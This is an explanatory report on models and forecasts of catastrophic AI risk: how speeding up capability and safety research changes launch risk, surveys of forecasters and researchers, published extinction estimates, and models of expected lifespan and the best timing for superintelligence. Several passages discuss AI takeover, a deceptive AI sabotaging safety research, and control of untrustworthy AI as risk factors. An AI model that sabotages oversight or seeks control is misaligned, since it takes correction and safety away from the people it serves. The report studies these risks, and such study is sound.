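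The effect of a delay therefore depends on how people bring it about. Stopping AI research while chip production continues would create an overhang, which slowing both would avoid. McAleese favours delaying dangerous technologies in general while speeding up protective ones, though he recognises that this would take extensive international coordination.

One reader of McAleese's work doubted that risk would fall in a straight line, since going from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than going from 50% to 49%. The exponential curve allows for this because its decline slows as the risk gets lower. If both curves start at 50% and fall by one point in the first year, the straight line reaches zero after 50 years, while the exponential curve is still at 18%.

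### Passing through a dangerous period faster

Economists have studied the same problem for technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can make humanity safer in the long run even if some new technologies are dangerous. Let A be the level of technology, Ȧ the speed at which it advances, and δ(A) the yearly risk of living at that level. The cumulative risk is

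X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves the risk people face there.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year until it develops technology that makes it safe. If that takes 40 years, the annual risks add up to an X of 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If development goes twice as fast, it takes 20 years and the chance is just under 10%. If the technology never arrives, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

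The argument gets stronger as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner. Some doubt how far such models can guide decisions. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the paper, accepts that richer people would want to spend more on safety, but argues that other equally reasonable assumptions can overturn the model's conclusions.

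For superintelligence, the main difficulty is that much of the risk may come from creating it, and that part does not depend on how long people live at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case separately by letting the yearly risk grow with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of development and ζ describes how steeply risk rises with speed. Doubling the speed then multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). This leaves the risk unchanged if ζ is 1, raises it by 41% if ζ is 1.5, and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5. Nobody knows ζ for AI, but rushed testing and overlapping experiments would push it above 1.

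In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". They keep the exception for cases where danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

The result also applies only if all technologies that affect risk speed up together. Automated AI research might speed up AI years before it speeds up medicine, policing or government. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger grows with technology, while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, danger increases too quickly for the safeguards to offset it, so the cumulative risk becomes infinite and a catastrophe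 is certain.

### Calendar years and years of safety work

Under the curve P₀ × e^(−λt), safety also improves on a fixed schedule. Because t is measured in calendar years, risk falls by the same proportion each year, whatever researchers do and however much AI helps them. Gan's baseline model makes a similar assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same framework, safety knowledge grows at a constant rate in calendar time if safety research keeps the same share of compute and its productivity stays constant. The framework also allows productivity to change as AI improves.

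It makes more sense for risk to depend on how much safety work people have done. Let W be the amount of safety work, measured in years at the old pace, so that P = P₀ × e^(−λW). Suppose superintelligence is D years away at the old pace, AI capabilities now improve c times as fast, and safety research goes s times as fast. Superintelligence arrives after D/c years, and by then researchers have done sD/c years of safety work. The launch risk is

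P = P₀ × e^(−λDs/c)

The risk depends on the ratio s/c, so speeding up both fields equally leaves it unchanged. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and a λ of 0.1, with superintelligence eight years away at the old pace.

| Pace of capabilities | Pace of safety research | Arrival | Safety work done by then | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 8 years | 8 years | 9.0% |
| 2x | 3x | 4 years | 12 years | 6.0% |
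| 2x | 2x | 4 years | 8 years | 9.0% |
| 2x | 1.5x | 4 years | 6 years | 11.0% |
| 2x | 1x | 4 years | 4 years | 13.4% |
| 2x | 0.5x | 4 years | 2 years | 16.4% |

A forecaster who counts calendar years gets 13.4% whenever the pace of capabilities research doubles. That is right only if AI doesn't speed up safety research. If safety research speeds up somewhat, risk rises less. If it speeds up as much as capabilities research, an earlier date adds no transition risk and slightly reduces background risk.

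Counting calendar years can also understate the rise, partly because competition may slow safety research, as in the last row. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that companies in a race have an incentive to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

Another reason is that the lost years may be the most productive ones. If AI close to human level can triple the pace of safety research, and four years pass between its arrival and superintelligence, researchers do 12 years' worth of safety work in that time. If faster capability research shortens the transition to one year, they do only three years' worth, so losing three calendar years removes nine years of work. At a λ of 0.1, losing nine years of work multiplies the risk by 2.5, whereas losing three would multiply it by 1.35. The lost time matters even more because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, much of safety research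 consists of testing existing systems.

Companies can change the amount of safety work directly by giving it more compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month transition from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the model, moving some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the transition, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The milestone dates do not change. These results follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of real risk. The model also assumes diminishing returns to compute, so raising safety research's share from 5% to 100% makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

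Faster safety research strengthens the case for waiting, because each year of delay achieves more. In Binder's example, doubling the pace of safety research lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 1% to 0.5%. The wait still shortens from 30 years to about 18, because the risk falls much faster.

### Which research speeds up first

The ratio s/c depends on how useful AI is in each field. In January 2026, a forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research would speed up tenfold first. The order could matter a great deal, because if capability research reaches that pace two years before safety research, it makes 20 years' worth of progress in that time while safety research makes two.

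The forecaster rated ten fields from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how clearly researchers can tell success from failure, how much creativity the work needs, how far compute limits it, and how easily a deceptive AI could sabotage it. The ratings combined the forecaster's judgement with that of three AI models. A higher score means AI should speed up the field sooner.

| Capability research | Score | Safety research | Score |
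|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and software that let a model act as an agent | 7.4 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.9 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 7.1 | Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do) | 5.8 |
| Training data | 6.2 | Interpretability (finding out how models work inside) | 5.5 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 6.2 | Oversight of AI more capable than its supervisors | 4.8 |
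| Algorithms for the main training run | 5.4 | Alignment theory | 4.0 |
| Average | 6.4 | Average | 5.2 |

Capability research scored higher than safety research mainly because it has clearer measures of success, needs less original insight and offers companies larger profits. For example, a researcher can immediately see a reduction in training costs but may have no way to test a theory of alignment. Some safety research still scored higher than work on the main training algorithms.

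This is weak evidence because the forecaster spent about a week on it and chose the weights by judgement. The result is also especially sensitive to the weight on compute, the one factor that strongly favours safety research. Doubling that weight shrinks the gap between the averages from 1.2 points to about 0.15. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much a shortage of compute would slow capability research, which is unresolved.

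One critic thought AI might speed up both fields about equally if it does not try to sabotage safety work. The forecaster replied that removing sabotage from the model would not change the conclusion. The published scores support this, since the gap falls only from 1.2 to 0.9.

The same critic argued that capability research will become harder to automate as AI improves, because once AI can do tasks that take a person weeks, researchers need very long tests to tell whether a new model is better. Safety researchers can still learn much of what they need from short tests. Another commenter noted that large amounts of mediocre output help with some safety work. For example, researchers can use thousands of simple simulated attacks to design defences, whereas many mediocre ideas for training a model are of little use.

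Chan and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, accept that AI could speed up safety research too. They report that AI systems working by themselves have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. This shows that AI can help with at least some safety work, but it is weak evidence that AI can help with alignment theory or other fields where progress is hard to judge.

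They are less optimistic about oversight. As AI takes over research, people may lose the expertise they need to notice mistakes, and nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to supervise other AI. Safety researchers who use AI have to check its results, and if checking is slow, s will be lower than the AI's output would suggest. The evidence suggests that capability research will probably speed up more than safety research at first, but it is too limited to estimate the difference.

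### Safeguards that take human time

Even very fast safety research does not speed up everything that makes AI safe, because legislators still have to debate laws and governments still have to negotiate treaties. Chan and colleagues estimate that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, but slow decisions inside organisations may delay the defenders.

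*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares speeding up technological progress to slowing people down. If a century of progress took place in a decade, it would be as if people had lived through the century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At the same speedup, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

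They also describe how fixed procedures slow urgent work. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. It held the meeting on emergency use of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced the trial results. Faster laboratory research would not have shortened the notice period.

The effect of slow institutions on risk depends on whether safety research can make up for them. Suppose that at the old pace, research and human institutions each provide half of the yearly fall in risk. If AI then makes both capability and safety research ten times as fast, the superintelligence that was eight years away arrives in about ten months. Researchers still complete eight years' worth of work, but institutions have only ten months. If the two kinds of progress add together, the launch risk is 12.9%, compared with 9.0% on the old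 schedule. If safety research reduces risk only when institutions put it into practice, their slower pace limits the reduction and the risk is 18.5%, almost as high as with no preparation.

Neither version is likely to be exactly right. A better training method can protect people as soon as one company adopts it, whereas international limits on AI need governments to agree and inspectors to check compliance. But some of the slow work can begin now, and safeguards that are ready before research speeds up do not have to keep pace with it.

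### How modellers choose the rate of safety progress

No dataset measures λ. Gan writes that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." Researchers would need to know how much a year of safety work reduces the chance of extinction, and they have no past launches of superintelligence from which to calculate it. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but nobody knows how to convert a change in that number into a change in extinction risk.

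Modellers therefore choose λ by judgement, and their choices differ widely. In McAleese's model, the risk falls from 50% to 49% in a year, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.02. Binder uses 0.1 as an illustration. Gan's main scenario implies about 1.03, so a year of safety research removes 64% of the later risk. Under these three values, losing one year of preparation multiplies a small launch risk by 1.02, 1.11 and 2.8 respectively.

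Gan estimated how quickly safety research reduces risk by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group put the chance of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control, at 75% if companies go from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed, and at about 40% under strict limits on risk. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause at the start of the transition, with safety research continuing as usual. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk for the pause to lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. This rate depends on the group's judgement of what the limits would achieve.

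The three values also apply to different periods. McAleese was writing about research in 2022, while Gan's rate applies once AI can do all of a company's coding. Safety research may well be more productive then, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones and have better AI to help them. But λ could also fall as researchers run out of easy ideas, so there is no strong reason to expect it to stay constant.

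The uncertainty affects whether regulators can limit both risk and delay. Gan considers a rule that would limit each of three companies to a risk of about 1.6% a month and delay AI by at most a year. At the fitted rate of safety progress, a company that used all its compute for safety research would need at least 17 months to make the final system safe enough, and the rule allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted rate implies, no policy can meet both limits.

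## What forecasters say about risk if research accelerates

Nobody can measure how much a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction, so some researchers ask forecasters to estimate the effect of speed directly. The forecasters estimate how likely extreme events are if AI research accelerates, or how likely a catastrophe is for each possible arrival date of advanced AI.

### A pilot survey on threefold acceleration

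In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts had done technical AI research or had forecast AI progress. Superforecasters are people with very accurate forecasting records on general questions, such as the top 2% of entrants in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

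The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR and FRI defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is hard to calculate for models of very different ability because no single benchmark suits them all. The definition relies instead on an imagined panel of experts who would compare the models by their economic value.

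The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up substantially, and that growth in physical compute was unlikely to do so.

The forecasters then answered again, assuming that AI had reached certain research abilities. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. They moved closer together almost entirely because the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would have given both groups little new information, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration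 more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 makes 8% look too low. It does not meet the forecast's definition, since it covers one company, uses benchmark scores and has a more recent baseline. But the last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. If the pace is 2x at the start and grows exponentially, it has to double about every 22 months to average 3x over that period. Most growth rates that forecasters now consider are faster than that.

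### Agreement about speed, disagreement about consequences

METR and FRI also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The answers should not be treated as probabilities of extinction, because none of the four events was human extinction and some could be harmless. For example, an economic boom could double energy use.

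The median expert gave every one of these events a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave every one less than 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their probabilities considerably and by similar proportions, so the gap remained. For example, if both groups doubled their estimates, 18% would become 36% for the experts and 0.5% would become 1% for the superforecasters.

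The published medians also set a rough limit on how much a threefold acceleration could have changed the answers. For any event E and acceleration A,

P(E given A) ≤ P(E)/P(A)

because A and E cannot happen together more often than E happens. Someone who gives acceleration a 20% chance, like the median expert, can therefore make E at most five times as likely by assuming it. If the superforecasters' risk rose by the same proportion, it would go from 0.5% to no more than 2.5%. They would still be far below the 18% that experts gave without assuming any acceleration. This treats each group's medians as if they were one person's answers, so it is only approximate.

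The written explanations show why the gap was so large. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether such an acceleration would mean AGI. They also doubted that AGI would transform energy use, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention. Better measurements of research speed could settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration, but very little of it about the effects.

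With so few participants, one person can change a median substantially. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so a median of 18% could come from answers of 17% and 19% or from answers of 1% and 35%. METR warns that some results are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. It also found signs that some participants had interpreted the definitions differently.

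### Estimating risk by arrival date

Another way to connect speed with risk is to ask for a separate risk for each period in which AGI might arrive. In 2022, one forecaster did this for five periods, and also estimated how likely AGI was to arrive in each. The chance of an existential catastrophe ranged from 65% if AGI came before 2025 to 45% if it came after 2060. Multiplying each risk by the chance of arrival and adding the results gives the overall risk:

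0.65 × 1% + 0.60 × 8% + 0.55 × 28% + 0.50 × 25% + 0.45 × 38% = 50.45%

If AGI arrives earlier, total risk rises even when the forecaster's risk for each arrival period stays the same. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The table divides those probabilities among the forecaster's periods by rough interpolation. The table's last column uses invented dates that are much earlier than these.

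| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance of arrival: 2022 forecast | Chance of arrival: Astral Codex Ten | Chance of arrival: very early dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 13% | 3% |
| **Overall risk** | | **50.45%** | **54%** | **58%** |

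For this forecaster, raising the chance of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 80% adds only eight percentage points to the risk. If AGI were certain to arrive before 2030, the total would be 60%. The arrival date therefore affects this estimate much less than whatever already puts the risk at about 50%.

The forecaster explained this by considering three ways AI could be made safe. They saw a 10% chance that it would be fairly easy, in which case timing hardly matters. They gave another 20% to success through hard technical work, where extra years help most, and a further 20% to technical work combined with strong help from governments and coordination. The effect of waiting was unclear in the last case. A longer wait would probably bring more warning incidents that prompt people to act, but the leading developers might by then be companies that care less about safety.

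This calculation changes the dates but keeps the risk for each period fixed. News that AI is speeding up AI research may change those risks too, because it suggests a shorter transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the forecaster therefore raised the risk for 2025 to 2030 from 60% to 70%, the total in the last column would rise by another eight points, to 66%, which is as large an increase as the change in dates produced.

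The question also left AGI undefined, and one reader asked which definition people were using. Astral Codex Ten uses the term to mean AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the forecaster had something more powerful in mind, the table combines the risk of one kind of AI with the arrival dates of another.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve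 itself recursively.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Some participants said academics risk ridicule if they discuss an intelligence explosion. Others pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

The study supports the claim that many researchers who have thought about faster AI research think it raises the risk. It cannot show by how much, because it is qualitative. Its sample may also not represent the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, 14% agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 participants were found through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it.

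Larger surveys do give probabilities, but their questions do not connect risk with the speed of research. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a version about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years.

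The paper on the public event reports that an audience at Harvard answered almost the same question, with a mean of 50.5% before the event began. People who attend a discussion of AI risk are probably more worried than most. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent the catastrophe. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had improved a great deal by then. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the survey provides no way to separate their effects.

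### What prominent people said in late 2026

Warnings from well-known researchers received wide attention after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

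Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI with human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke mainly about takeover in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He defined takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with people unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require everyone to die. He also said that no model or set of past cases could supply a probability, so any number was a subjective opinion.

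| Person | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Next decade | Over 10% | None stated |
| Irving | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% | None stated |
| Williams | Human extinction | Three years | 70% | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

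Christiano gave the one-year estimate in an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence and happens in half the cases where superintelligence arrives, the one-year risk would be about 17%. That is consistent with his remark that the risk would be significantly above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed.

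Mother Jones quotes Cotra as expecting that AI systems produced by a runaway feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her statement is about what AI could do, not whether it would start a conflict, and it includes no probability of catastrophe. Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee, in a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz, said that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

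Sceptics give far lower numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, alongside 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Shapira reports in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that the economist Noah Smith raised his estimate about tenfold in 2026, from 0.1%. The Los Angeles Times summarises the optimists' reasons: companies test and monitor their systems, societies have usually fixed dangerous problems as they appeared, and an AI would still need people to build and control things in the physical world.

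A forecaster can also expect very fast progress and no catastrophe. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investor, expects AI to begin improving itself recursively within a year. But in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single AI could take control of the future because AI development has many participants and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Yet he also gives a 5% chance that silicon substitutes will have replaced every human body by 2050. Many people would count that as extinction, so they could agree with him about what will happen and still report a very different risk.

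### Why an average would mean little

The mean of the three extinction estimates in the table is about 43%, but it doesn't estimate the risk over any particular period, because Hubinger's figure covers ten years, Williams's covers three and Irving's has no stated period. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% would be about 1% a year and Williams's 70% about 33% a year. Neither said that the risk was constant, and Irving's figure can't be converted to an annual risk without a period.

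Williams also assumed that nobody regulates or slows AI. If, for example, a slowdown had a 50% chance and reduced his 70% risk estimate to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. Comparing his number with Hubinger's would require his own views on how likely a slowdown is and how much it would reduce the risk. Including Christiano's estimates in the comparison would mix extinction with takeovers that some or most people survive.

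The estimates are not independent either. Mother Jones describes the people who work on extreme AI risks as a small world, citing Cotra and Christiano, who are married. Christiano named the reports on Anthropic's pace as one of two main reasons he recently came to expect faster progress, and Lifland gave his warning when reacting to METR's finding. An error in that finding would therefore affect several estimates. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

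Newspapers and podcasts also favour extreme estimates, because a researcher who says 70% or zero makes a better story than one who says 3%. The published range shows that informed people disagree widely, but not how many of them hold each view.

### Track records

In at least one recent forecast, the median expert underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a survey that closed in December 2025, FRI asked its panel how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of the 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

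AI nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts more than seven months early. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their medians were about three and a half hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That date may be too late, given how quickly AI passed or neared their short-term predictions, and the pilot's 20% and 8% may have been too low for similar reasons.

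These mistakes don't show that the superforecasters' risk estimates were also too low, because the superforecasters mostly doubted that faster AI would lead to extreme events, and a programming test can't check that. Track records also don't clearly favour people with short timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

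The wording of questions can distort results even in a large survey. FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. A critic objects in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that FRI reported these percentages as probabilities. A panelist who felt certain that progress would be slow, but expected 30% of the panel to disagree, would appear to give slow progress only a 70% chance.

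Forecasts of human extinction can barely be scored, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival is only weak evidence for choosing between low estimates. Suppose an observer considers two forecasters equally credible, and one puts the risk over the next decade at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the observer should shift only from 50:50 to about 47:53 in favour of the second.

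Forecasts of less extreme events can be scored sooner. By 2029, METR and FRI should be able to judge whether a threefold acceleration happened. If it did, changes in energy use and the number of large disasters would begin to show whether the experts or the superforecasters had predicted its consequences more accurately.

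## Models of expected lifespan

Estimating how long people can expect to live requires a date for advanced AI, a probability of extinction, people's chance of dying before the AI arrives, and the length of their lives afterwards if all goes well. This last assumption usually affects the estimate most.

### One person's chances

In 2023 a forecaster writing under a pseudonym published a simulation called *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It runs through one person's future many times, in five steps:

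1. Until AGI arrives, the person faces the yearly risk of death for their age in US life tables.
2. AGI arrives on a date drawn at random from a distribution with a median of 2034, which the author fitted to forecasts on the website Metaculus.
3. AGI either kills everyone or does not. The chance of survival is higher the later AGI arrives, up to 98%, and follows the author's own "relatively pessimistic" estimates.
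4. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that AGI eventually helps them to solve ageing.
5. Solving it takes another five years on average, and people keep dying at today's rates until then.

For someone born in 2001 who lives in the US, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
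| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

Of the 90% who live until AGI arrives, 39% die from it. The 35% therefore mostly reflects the author's own view of the risk. Ordinary causes of death matter little for someone so young, but more for older people. Under the author's assumption about the wait, a person whose yearly risk of death is m dies before the cure with probability m/(m + 0.2). This probability is 1% if m is 0.2%, and 23% if m is 6%.

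The author also tried milder inputs, in which the risk from AGI falls exponentially from 15% in 2023 to 1% in 2060 and AGI takes longer to arrive. The author describes these timelines as twice as long but tripled every waiting time, which moved the median to 2056. With these inputs, most people have a 1% to 4% chance of dying from AGI, and the most likely outcomes are dying before AGI arrives and living to see ageing solved. Much of this improvement comes from AGI arriving later. On the milder risk curve, AGI carries a risk of about 1.3% if it arrives in 2056 but 6.7% if it arrives in 2034.

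The 2034 median is now out of date, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even on the milder curve, arrival in 2028 carries a risk of about 10%. But in both curves the risk depends on the year of arrival and not on how much safety work has been done by then, so they may overstate the effect of an earlier date.

The author warns that these results are not a reason to hurry. Faster AI development would save some people from dying before AGI arrives, but would also make AGI more likely to kill them. For the person born in 2001, hurrying could remove at most the 10% chance of dying before AGI, compared with a 35% chance of dying because of it. The author expects that even selfish people would mostly gain more from working on AI safety and looking after their health than from hurrying.

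Calculating expected lifespan from the simulation's probabilities requires assigning a lifespan to each outcome. The author guesses that 60% of people who could live for a very long time would choose to, which gives someone born in 1990 about a 24% chance of living past 1,000. That chance adds at least 240 years to the person's expected lifespan, far more than all the other outcomes combined.

### The risk at which launching breaks even

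Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates directly in years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

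Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Compared with never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, each year of it counts double.

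The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. The table includes Bostrom's cases of 60 and 1,400 years and three others calculated with his formula.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even risk if life is equally good | If it is twice as good | If it is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% | 96% |
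| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

If superintelligence cured many diseases but left ageing alone, 60 years might be a reasonable guess for remaining life expectancy, and the break-even risk would be 33% instead of the 97% implied by 1,400 years. In the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He considers the figure cautious, because superintelligence could also prevent the accidents and infections that still kill healthy 20-year-olds.

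The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can also launch later at a lower risk, waiting may be worthwhile even when the risk of launching now is far below 97%.

### The best time to launch

The timing model uses the curve from the models of extinction risk, in which a launch after t years has a risk of P₀ × e^(−λt). Life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−λt))/m₁

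The first part is the average time people live before the launch. The second part is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by their chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years (1/m₁) that survivors can then expect to live.

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk P at a rate of λP a year. Meanwhile a share m₀ of people die each year, and a fraction 1 − P of them would have survived the launch. People are also alive while they wait, which offsets a small part of the loss. Setting the gain equal to the loss shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

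P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

The wait is ln(P₀/P*)/λ years, or zero if the risk is already below P*.

This closely resembles Binder's condition for the survival of humanity, δ/(λ + δ), with individual mortality in place of background extinction risk. Replacing the 0.1% background risk in Binder's example with a mortality of 2.5% a year raises the tolerable launch risk from about 1% to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. The small term m₁ lowers this to 19%. The tolerable risk is higher because deaths from old age now count against waiting. They don't affect Binder's result because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

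The next table gives some of Bostrom's waiting times, with the launch risk his formula implies. It includes one correction from a reader who reprogrammed the model and found that the wait for a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year should be 31.4 years, not the published 14.3.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
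|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

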